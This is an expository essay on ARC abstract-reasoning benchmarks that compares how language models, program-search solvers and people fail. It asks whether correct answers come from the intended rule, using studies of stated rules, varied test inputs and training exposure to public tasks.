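When a solver accepts a wrong rule, it is usually a false-positive rule, such as the corner rule in the made-up task about the most common colour. More searching doesn't help, because the rule fits every demonstration, and can make things worse. As DreamCoder built new operations out of old ones, its programs grew longer and more of them failed on the test input. Solvers that favour the same kinds of rule should give the same wrong grid on these tasks.

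A solver's score doesn't separate the classes of failure. DreamCoder found no fitting program for 325 of the 400 public training tasks, but that count alone doesn't show how many of those tasks had rules its language could express.

### How often a fitting program is wrong

The rate of false-positive rules depends on what one counts. These are DreamCoder's results:

| | Training tasks | Evaluation tasks |
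|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a fitting program | 75 | 23 |
| Right on the test | 70 | 18 |
| Wrong on the test | 5 (7%) | 5 (22%) |

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee give DreamCoder's rate of wrong answers as 1.25%, or 10 out of all 800 tasks. DreamCoder produced an answer for only 98 of those tasks, and it was wrong on about 10% of them.

Li and colleagues found a similar rate, about 9%, for their program writer, but they counted programs rather than tasks, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

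Li and colleagues estimate that a majority vote would remove about half of these errors. Suppose 100 programs fit the demonstrations, and 80 give the right grid while 20 give a wrong one. Picking a program at random fails one time in five, but a vote always succeeds. If only 20 give the right grid and 80 give the wrong one, a random pick succeeds one time in five, and the vote never succeeds on its first attempt. The errors that remain after a vote are therefore the ones the model makes consistently, and a second solver trained on similar code may well make them too.

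### Errors in reading and writing the grid

A solver can also misread the input, or find the right rule and then misapply it. Language models had serious trouble reading the input in 2023. In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 50 easy tasks that ARGA, a small search program, had already solved using only 15 operations. GPT-4 solved 13 of them from plain text, and only three of those answers came with correct reasoning. With the least suitable text format and a simpler prompt, it solved five.

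Xu and colleagues traced much of the problem to vertical objects, whose cells end up far apart in the text. To test this, they rotated tasks with clearly horizontal or vertical objects by 90 degrees. GPT-4 did much worse on the vertical versions, although the puzzles were otherwise identical. It also did better on a new set of puzzles whose grids had only one row.

They then used ARGA to list the objects in each grid, with their positions and colours, and GPT-4 solved 23 of the 50 tasks, up from 13. ARGA had solved all 50, so its way of dividing a grid into objects was bound to suit them. This probably inflated the improvement, although Xu and colleagues report a similar pattern on the full training set. GPT-4 still failed 27 easy tasks even when given the objects, so it had other problems besides finding them.

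*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) puts more of the blame on perception. It classifies a model's errors on 50 tasks from Mini-ARC, a simplified version of the corpus, first when the model does everything in one stage and then when perception is a separate stage:

| | One stage | Separate perception stage |
|---|---|---|
| Perception errors | 38 | 22 |
| Other errors | 6 | 15 |
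| All errors | 44 | 37 |

The separate stage removed 16 perception errors, but total errors fell by only seven. Some tasks that the model had misread were too hard for it even when it read them correctly. So a perception error on a failed task doesn't show that perception was the only obstacle.

The size of the output grid is easier to check. In the tests by Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, GPT-4 gave a grid of the right size on 567 of 800 tasks and the right grid on 117 of those. It missed the size on about a third of the tasks it failed, some of which were too long for it to attempt. A year later, only about one in ten wrong answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the wrong size.

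A model that writes its answer cell by cell has more chances to make a mistake on a large grid, and Bober-Irizar and Banerjee found that language models had great difficulty with the largest tasks. People seem to be much less sensitive to size. In *H-ARC*, LeGris and colleagues found a weak correlation between output size and human success on the training tasks (−0.16) and almost none on the evaluation tasks (−0.02). Their participants could copy whole regions and fill areas with one click, so a bigger grid didn't always mean more work. Failures caused by size should therefore be shared among models that write out grids, but not with people or with solvers that run programs.

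### What strong models missed on ARC-AGI-2

By late 2025, the best models could read most grids well enough that other failures stood out. Land published a breakdown for his 29-candidate solver on the 167 test inputs in the public evaluation set:

| Outcome | Test inputs |
|---|---|
| Solved | 128 |
| No correct candidate among the 29 | 21 |
| Correct candidate present but not chosen | 17 |
| Stopped early because the first candidates agreed on a wrong answer | 1 |

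Many of the 21 tasks without a correct candidate seem to need a long chain of steps, each depending on the one before. In one task, the grid contains shapes that a person might see as spaceships with coloured particles inside. The solver has to recognise the ships, separate the inside of each from the outside, work out which way each ship points, and move the particles to its nose, making the ship longer. Land's impression is that models find some of the steps but skip or merge others.

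*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, the survey from March 2026, also attributes failures to depth, and puts the limit at two or three combined steps. With 50 operations, there are 2,500 possible two-step programs and 6.25 million four-step ones. The survey found that scores fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3 between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 whatever the approach, which suggests that very different solvers share this difficulty.

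In several of the tasks where Land's judge passed over a correct candidate, the test input contained something that the demonstrations did not. In one, water flows downward in every demonstration, but the test input adds walls that block it. Most candidates let the water flow as before. Their rule is a false positive because it fits all the demonstrations but fails on the test input, and the judge chose it because many candidates agreed. A person would probably expect a wall to stop water, which is the kind of core knowledge that ARC assumes.

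Newer models have overcome most of these difficulties. GPT-6.2 scored less than three points lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. Because the tasks it missed are secret, outsiders can't tell whether they involve long chains, new elements in the test input or something else.

### The mistakes people make

LeGris and colleagues compared people's wrong answers in *H-ARC* with those of two solvers from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Greenblatt's program-writing system.

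| Share of wrong answers | People, training tasks | People, evaluation tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Greenblatt's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong height or width | 31.8% | 26.5% | 10.3% | 8.3% |
| Copy of a grid shown in the task | 10.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% | 3.5% |

People were more likely to submit a grid of the wrong size or one they had been shown. Some may have given up.

Wrong answers of the right size, from people and from both solvers, differed from the correct grid in 19% of cells on average. But a person's wrong answer differed from a solver's in 25% of cells, and LeGris and colleagues concluded that people and machines make substantially different errors. The comparison lacks a baseline, because two people who fail the same task may also give quite different grids, and the study doesn't report how different.

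In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) study the rules behind the errors. They start with a correct program for a task and a wrong grid that somebody submitted. A language model then edits up to eight lines of the program to try to make it produce that grid. In the made-up task, for example, it could change "most common colour" to "colour of the top-left cell" to explain a grid of 8s. The researchers run each edited program and keep it only if its output matches the wrong grid, allowing for one or two mismatched cells on larger grids.

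Removing blank grids, copies and near misses left 7,402 wrong attempts by people, and the method could explain 49% of them. It could also explain between 51% and 63% of the errors that two open reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, made on the 400 training tasks.

Only 1.7% of the explained human errors came from rules that fit every demonstration. Another 21% came from rules that fit some of them, and the rest from rules that fit none. A program-writing solver would have rejected nearly all of these rules by running them on the demonstrations. In one task, the solver has to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. Many people coloured the rightmost shape red, which works in the first two demonstrations and fails in the third.

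The 1.7% is probably too low. The editing procedure replaces lines but doesn't add any, so it will tend to miss wrong rules that are more complicated than the right one. Under this procedure, someone who knew the rule but forgot a step on the test input would also appear to hold a rule that fits no demonstration.

The reasoning models made the same general kinds of mistake as people. Both groups' wrong rules tended to be simpler than the correct ones, even after correcting for the method's tendency to shorten programs. The most common error in both groups was basing the answer on the wrong feature, such as position instead of frequency. This accounted for 45% of people's explained errors and 64% of Qwen's.

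With more reasoning, GPT-OSS made fewer errors, and the kind of errors changed. It solved 25% of the tasks at low reasoning effort and 72% at high effort. At high effort, its wrong rules were closer in length to the correct ones, and more of them fit at least some of the demonstrations. A strong model's remaining errors are therefore more likely to come from a sensible but mistaken rule, so another strong model is more likely to share them.

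The researchers also trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors by the operations that the edits had added or removed. Given one human error and one machine error on the same task, a classifier could identify the machine error about two times in three, compared with half the time by guessing. It did not reliably beat guessing for the two strongest model settings. Models were two to three times as likely as people to insert arithmetic, such as doubling a number, and people more often left out a drawing or colouring step. The classifiers only counted operations, so they could have missed subtler differences.

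### Which tasks people find hard

Similar kinds of error don't imply failures on the same tasks. *H-ARC* offers one comparison, on the 400 evaluation tasks with two attempts:

| | Greenblatt's system solved | Greenblatt's system failed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person solved | 166 | 225 |
| Nobody solved | 2 | 7 |

People also solved 166 of the 168 tasks that the system solved, or 99%. But about ten people tried each task, and at least one of them succeeded on 98% of the whole set, so the overlap would be about 98% even for a solver whose successes were unrelated to people's. The table shows that someone can solve almost every task, but it is weak evidence on whether the same tasks are hard for people and machines.

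Li and colleagues used the *H-ARC* data to sort the evaluation tasks into five equal groups by how hard people found them. All their models beat the average person on the hardest fifth and trailed on the easiest. They suggest that some rules are very hard for people to see but short in Python and easy for a network to learn. They also suggest that people have prior knowledge that the Python-generated practice tasks don't supply.

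That may be right, but almost any solver whose difficulties differ from people's would produce this crossover. For example, a solver that solved 57% of the tasks in every group, about the overall score of Li's best combination, would do better than people in groups where people's success rate is below 57% and worse in groups where it is above.

Chance exaggerates the effect because only about ten people tried each task, and some tasks landed in the hardest group because those ten happened to do badly. The spread of success rates suggests that a new group of people would do roughly ten percentage points better on the hardest fifth of tasks and ten points worse on the easiest fifth.

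The 2026 study by LeGris and colleagues avoids the grouping by correlating success rates across all 400 training tasks. A correlation of 1 means that two groups rank the tasks in the same order of difficulty, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.30 to 0.34 between people and each model setting, and 0.49 to 0.82 between model settings.

People and models agree somewhat about which tasks are hard, but models agree with one another more. The small number of people per task can't explain the gap, since it would lower the correlation by only about 15%. However, the comparison covers only two models, one of them at three levels of effort, and the highest correlations may come from comparing that model with itself at different levels. The tasks are also public, so both models could have seen the same solutions in training. They would then find the same tasks easy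 for a reason that doesn't apply to people.

### When a shared wrong answer is good evidence

Two solvers that both get a task right submit the same grid, even if they used different methods. If they submit the same wrong grid, that suggests they used similar methods, because there are so many possible wrong grids. In the made-up task, two solvers that both submit a grid of 8s have probably both used the corner rule, or at least a rule that picks the same cell.

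This evidence is much stronger when hardly anyone else submits the same wrong grid, because two unrelated failures can easily match on a common one. If the different wrong grids for a task make up shares q₁, q₂, … of all its wrong answers, two unrelated failures will match with probability q₁² + q₂² + … . On the test input where 12 of Land's candidates gave one wrong grid and 8 gave another, two wrong candidates picked at random would match at least about a quarter of the time. Chance matches are also likely when a task has few possible answers. If a task requires picking one of four shapes, two solvers that each pick a wrong one at random will agree a third of the time.

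Ahn and colleagues take the wrong grids that many of their participants shared as a sign that people use similar rules of thumb. This is reasonable for elaborate errors, but some shared errors have simpler causes. Between 5% and 7% of the wrong answers in *H-ARC* were copies of the test input. Two solvers that return the input unchanged may share only their failure to find a rule, so the 2026 study removed such answers before looking for rules.

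Ambiguous tasks are another exception. The 12 and the 8 candidates on Land's test input mostly agreed on the main rule, which stamps a pattern onto the grid at marked places. The demonstrations don't show whether to cut off a stamp that doesn't fit at the grid's edge or leave it out. Solvers that make the same choice there have made the same guess about a detail, which is little evidence of how they found the rule. The judge sensibly used its two attempts to submit one grid for each reading, and one was correct.

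Even when two solvers make the same elaborate error, they may have followed different rules. In the 2026 study, two different programs produced the typical wrong grid. Suppose a task turns single cells into 3 by 3 squares of a new colour, and a solver leaves the centre of each square in its old colour. The solver may have a rule that colours only the background around each cell, or it may have drawn the outline of each square and failed to fill it in. Telling these explanations apart would require another test input on which they predict different grids.

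## Whether a correct answer came from the intended rule

A wrong rule doesn't always cost a solver the point. In the made-up task, the corner rule failed where "fill the grid with the most common colour" succeeded, but only because the test input had an 8 in its top-left corner. Reflecting the same test input from left to right puts a 3 in the corner:

```
                   input      output

test input         3 3 8      3 3 3
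                   8 3 5      3 3 3
                   3 1 3      3 3 3
```

Counting colours and reading a single cell can both give the same grid of 3s, so two solvers would get credit for the same task even if they had used different rules.

This kind of luck isn't rare. If five of the nine cells share a colour and their arrangement is random, that colour is in the top-left corner five times in nine, so the corner rule gets 56% of such inputs right. It would get three in a row right 17% of the time, and ten in a row 0.3% of the time. More test inputs therefore help, but well-chosen ones help more:

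| Test input, row by row | Most common colour | Top-left cell | Most common colour in the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 3 8 / 8 3 5 / 3 1 3 | 3s | 3s | 3s |
| 8 3 3 / 5 3 8 / 3 1 3 | 3s | 8s | 3s |
| 8 8 3 / 5 3 3 / 3 1 3 | 3s | 8s | 8s |

The last two inputs are enough to tell the three rules apart, because each rule gives a different pair of answers.

### Many tasks about one concept

Researchers can also test a solver on new tasks that need the same idea as one it has solved. *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) tested the program that came second in the 2020 competition this way. The program had solved one ARC task where the answer is the colour of the topmost stripe and another where every object moves to a red boundary. With three guesses per task, it solved 29% of the new tasks about top and bottom and 8% of those about boundaries.

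Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, built a larger test on this plan. They chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "count", and wrote ten fairly easy tasks for each by hand. Each task has three test inputs, 480 in all. Tasks for the same concept differ a lot. One task for sameness keeps only the objects of the same shape, and another keeps only the lines that run in the same direction. A third splits the grid in two and keeps both halves if they match, but only the left half if they don't.

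People solved 91% of the test inputs within three guesses and averaged at least 83% on every concept. The winner of the 2020 competition solved about half. GPT-4 solved 19%, or 25% with a setting that made its answers more varied. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) reports that fuller instructions and a worked example raised GPT-4's score to 33%. On 48 especially simple tasks, GPT-4 scored 69% from text, while a version that could read images scored at most 25% from pictures.

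These scores are out of date, but the design is still useful. A solver that does well on a whole group of tasks is unlikely to depend on one lucky shortcut. It could still use a different shortcut on each task, so we can't tell from the group score which rule produced any single answer. Each human participant saw only one of a task's three test inputs, so the data don't show how consistently individuals applied their rules.

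### Many test inputs for one task

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote software that generates tasks for the same 16 concepts. They produced 1,600 tasks, each with three demonstration pairs and ten test inputs, then checked them by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the individual test inputs right. It solved at least one of the ten inputs on 93% of the tasks, but all ten on only 23%.

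A test with one input per task would therefore have given the model credit for far more tasks than it could solve reliably. But some of the failures are probably slips in applying the right rule. A model that always found the rule and wrote 90% of its grids correctly would get all ten right on only 35% of tasks. The wrong answers could help separate slips from shortcuts, because a shortcut should produce errors that follow another rule, while slips should be scattered. Results for people on the same ten inputs would also help, but the study has none.

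Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small vision network from scratch on the demonstration pairs. It solved all ten test inputs on 2% of the tasks when trained on three pairs per task, and on 58% when trained on 24. The extra pairs rule out more wrong rules, but they also gave the network eight times as much training data, which would have helped even if no task had a shortcut.

*PotARCin* tests rules directly by asking a model to write a program for each of ARC-AGI-1's 400 public training tasks, then running each program on about 300 other examples of the same task. In a separate conversation, the model answers the original test input in the usual way.

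| Model | Correct output grid | Program correct on the other examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 74% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 57% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 65% |

Four of the five models produced correct grids more often than correct programs, by 10 to 21 percentage points. Bad code explains little of this gap, since 84% of the failed programs ran and returned at least one wrong grid. The gap doesn't directly count lucky answers, because the model had to find the rule again in each conversation. On 50 new tasks that the researchers wrote, the models got 17% to 64% of the grids right but only 6% to 25% of the programs.

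### How far a variation can go

An altered task is a fair test only if the demonstrations give some reason to expect the change. One ARC-AGI-1 task uses 3 by 3 grids in which each row has one grey cell, whose position determines the row's new colour. An existing generator for this task also makes wider grids, in which the colour depends on whether the grey cell is in the left, middle or right third of the row. That rule fits the demonstrations, but someone who had seen only 3 by 3 grids would have little reason to expect it. When *PotARCin* tested the models' programs on examples from generators that stretch rules in this way, accuracy fell to about 3%, a score that mostly reflects how the test examples were made.

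Enlarging a grid can still be a good test in other cases. Another rival rule for the made-up task, "fill the grid with the colour that covers exactly five cells", fits all three demonstrations and gives the correct test output. A 5 by 5 test input would reveal a solver that used this rule, and "most common colour" extends naturally to a grid of that size.

Recolouring needs similar care. *TraceViT* (2026) worked out which colours can change without breaking the original rule in 500 ARC-AGI-2 tasks. No colour can change in 80 of them, and at least one has to stay fixed in 324, for example because a legend links it to a shape. Recolouring the demonstrations and the test input together keeps the puzzle consistent, but may change its rule. Recolouring only the test input can make the task unanswerable.

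### Asking for the rule

The most direct approach is to ask the solver what rule it used. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, did this with three reasoning models and ConceptARC's 480 test inputs. (The paper first appeared as *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*) Each model had one attempt and had to return both a rule in English and an output grid. It received the task either as digits or as images, with or without permission to run Python code. These are the scores at medium reasoning effort:

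| | Digits | Digits, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

People, who saw images, got 73% right on their first attempt. A few of the models' errors were only in formatting. Claude's score rises from 60.2% to 72.5% if we count correct grids in a layout the prompt didn't ask for.

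The researchers classified each rule as intended, unintended or wrong. An intended rule captures the idea the task's author had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the demonstrations but relies on something else, and a wrong rule fails on at least one demonstration. In one task, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often and return the second smallest of them. This rule fits the demonstrations and happens to give the right answer, so it counts as unintended.

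One researcher classified each rule, another checked the classification, and the team discussed any disagreements. In a separate test of 192 rules, pairs of researchers working independently agreed 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70, so the classifications are usable but not exact.

The rules given for correct answers divided as follows. The models could run Python. The rules from people came from the 2023 ConceptARC study, which asked participants to explain each correct solution.

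| Correct answers from | Intended | Unintended | Wrong | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, digits | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, digits | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, digits | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| o3, images | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 3.0% |
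| People, images | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The image rows for Gemini and Claude cover only about 30 correct answers each.

Beger and colleagues conclude that when o3 received the puzzles as digits, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. The 7% counts every unclassified human rule as intended. It rises to 9% if those rules are excluded, and would be 26% if all of them were unintended or wrong. The gap is probably real, because people often explain sensible ideas unclearly, but its size is uncertain.

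People also had no digits to exploit, whereas in one task about "above and below", o3 recoloured cells according to which colour had the larger code number. When o3 had only images and no Python, four of its 59 correct answers (7%) across two effort levels came with an unintended rule, compared with about 21% in the matching runs with digits. The sample is small, and the tasks that o3 could solve from images may have been easier, but the digits seem to cause a good part of the problem. Nobody has tested what rules people would find if they had to read digits.

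In the study, the three models working with digits and Python stated 312 unintended rules, and 158 of them (51%) came with the correct grid. Intended rules came with the correct grid 89% of the time. A correct answer is therefore evidence that the model used the intended rule, but far from proof.

Extra test inputs don't always reveal that a solver used an unintended rule. In one task, the solver has to find the shape at the bottom of a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it, which is often the colour of a partly covered shape. According to Beger and colleagues, this rule would have worked on the task's other test inputs too.

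With images, accuracy instead understates how often models find the intended rule. The models that could use Python stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid: 40% against 29% for o3, 14% against 7% for Claude, and 24% against 6% for Gemini. They often misread the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. A solver that reads digits and one that reads images can therefore solve very different sets of puzzles even when both find the intended rule.

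Beger and colleagues also counted the test inputs for which each model stated the intended rule in at least one run. With digits, o3 did so on 412 of the 480 inputs, Claude on 346 and Gemini on 326, and at least one of the three did so on 454. o3 and Claude therefore both did so on at least 304 inputs (412 + 346 − 454), or 88% of Claude's total. Chance alone would give 86%, since o3 stated the intended rule on 86% of all the inputs. Part of o3's lead comes from extra attempts, because the researchers classified four text runs for o3 and only one for each of the others.

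### Whether the stated rule is the one the solver used

A model could reach its answer in one way and then state a rule that merely fits it. The evidence on this is mixed. Beger and colleagues found that the output grid followed the stated rule in 92% to 98% of cases with digits and 94% to 97% with images. Older models were less coherent; GPT-4's reasoning was mostly faulty in tests by Xu and colleagues.

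If a model's grid came from its stated rule, the two must agree, but agreement doesn't prove that the model used the rule. On the reflected test input, a model that had used only the corner could still produce an explanation about counting colours, and its grid of 3s would fit. Wrong answers give better evidence of the rule a model used. In a task that removes the top and bottom objects, Gemini produced a wrong grid, and its explanation was that it had sorted the shapes by size, then by colour number, and removed the first two. A model that was only generating a plausible explanation would probably not have produced that one.

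The rules that models state also change from run to run. Beger and colleagues gave each model 48 test inputs three times, and the stated rule fell into the same class all three times on only 54% to 56% of them. Some of this variation comes from the researchers' judgements, but a rule stated in one run is still weak evidence about what the model did in another.

*PotARCin* found that after a model had written a program that was right on a task's own examples, it still made mistakes on other questions about the same rule. Across the five models, the answers were wrong for 7% of judgements about whether a new pair followed the rule, 10% of attempts to work backwards from an output to an input, and 16% of attempts to invent a new pair. These error rates are better evidence of inconsistency than the result the paper emphasises, that only 21% of the wrong answers agreed with the model's own program.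 That result adds little, because a correct program has to disagree with a wrong answer. However, each question came in a new conversation, so a model might have found the rule once and missed it the next time.

Mondorf and colleagues instead compared the models' internal activity across tasks. They recorded Qwen3.5-27B's activity just after it had read the third demonstration pair. In one middle layer, activity for two tasks with the same kind of action, such as recolouring or moving objects, was more alike than activity for two tasks with different actions 73% of the time (chance would give 50%). Restricting the comparison to tasks that looked similar lowered this only to 72%. The pattern was stronger in the small vision network, at 86%.

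Two very different solvers therefore sort tasks in a similar way. But Mondorf and colleagues point out that they haven't shown the models use this information when answering. The categories are also broad. Grouping tasks by action would not distinguish the corner rule from the most-common-colour rule, because both fill the whole grid with one colour.

Solvers that write programs largely avoid the problem. In SOAR, Pourcel and colleagues prompt a language model to write a Python function that takes any input grid and returns the transformed one. The function produces the answer, so anyone can read the rule and run it on new inputs. Running it is often more informative than reading it, because a variable called `most_common` might hold the colour of the corner cell.

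However, the program doesn't show how the model came up with it, or how the model produced a grid that it wrote separately. In Nguyen and Trinh's system, for example, the model reasoned and produced a grid before writing its program, so the program might describe a different rule from the one the model used for the grid.

### Prior exposure to ARC

Two solvers can also succeed on the same task because both have seen it, or many tasks like it. ARC-AGI-1's public tasks have been online since 2019 and ConceptARC's since 2023. According to *PotARCin*, o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained on ARC-AGI-1's training tasks. Training on those tasks is legitimate, but it gives different models a shared source of knowledge.

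*ARC Prize 2025* describes a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the harness sent the model grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning still included the lines "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid," which match the colours ARC assigns to those digits. The usual numbering of colours on computer terminals would not explain this, because it makes 2 green and 3 yellow. Colour names would be much weaker evidence that a model already knew ARC in SOAR, whose prompt lists the colour for each digit.

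The report infers that ARC data are well enough represented in the model for it to recognise the format from arrays of digits alone. It argues that models now overfit to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in a new way, through broad knowledge of the public tasks instead of memorised answers. ARC Prize believes this knowledge helps models solve the tasks but can't say how much, or whether the models' developers intended it.

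The colour names are strong evidence that the model had learned the format and weaker evidence that it had learned what kinds of rule the tasks use, although it would probably have learned both from the same files. They are not evidence that it had memorised this particular task.

Hidden tasks protect well against memorised answers, and the private set does so better than the semi-private set used to test commercial models. Neither set protects against familiarity with the general style of ARC rules. *ARC Prize 2025* warns that a model trained on a lot of public data can overfit even to hidden tasks if they resemble the public ones too closely. Melanie Mitchell, one of ConceptARC's creators, suggested in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024) that the organisers should keep changing the hidden tasks. That would make leaks less useful, but it would remove the advantage of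 familiarity only if the new tasks were also of a different kind.

Beger and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the familiar format. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "@" and gave GPT-5.2 the public evaluation tasks twice in each form:

| | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% |
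| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% |

They suggest that training on ARC tasks has made the model overfit to the digits. That is plausible, but models have also been trained on far more tables of numbers than tables of punctuation, and Land found that an awkward text format alone can lower scores. Shuffling the digits would be a cleaner test, because it would keep the familiar characters and change only which colour each one stands for.

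### What would count as the same reason

The clearest case is two solvers that apply the same rule, meaning that their rules give the same output on every input the task could reasonably include, even if they are worded differently. If the rules are written as programs, a researcher can check this by running both on many new grids. On random 3 by 3 grids with five cells of one colour, the corner rule and the most-common-colour rule would disagree 44% of the time, so a few dozen grids would almost certainly reveal the difference.

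When a solver returns only a grid, there is no program to read, so its rule has to be inferred from its behaviour on altered tasks. The alterations should be ones for which plausible rival rules give different answers, as in the table at the start of this section. The results should also be compared with a second run of the same solver, because the tasks it passes can change between runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five of *PotARCin*'s tests on 185 tasks in one run and on 188 in another, but only 146 tasks were in both sets.

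Two solvers that get every altered task right give the same answers even if their methods differ. Their errors on other tasks are better evidence of whether they use the same rule, especially when both produce the same elaborate wrong grid and other solvers rarely do. Different errors don't prove that the rules differ, because one solver may have miscopied a cell.

A strong case that two solvers succeed for the same reason would therefore need evidence of equivalent rules, matching behaviour on altered tasks, and similar errors where errors occur. None of these studies makes all three comparisons for the same pair of solvers. Such a study could use the programs from *PotARCin* or from Mondorf and colleagues, which generate new examples and correct answers for each task.

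Even then, the solvers might have found the rule in different ways. Mitchell doubts that Greenblatt's system, which sampled thousands of programs per task, does any abstraction. She compares it to a chess computer that examines huge numbers of moves, whereas a good player recognises the type of position. If a sampled program and a person both count colours, they have the same rule for that task and should both handle new inputs to it. Whether the system and the person would also solve the same new tasks depends on how each searches for rules.
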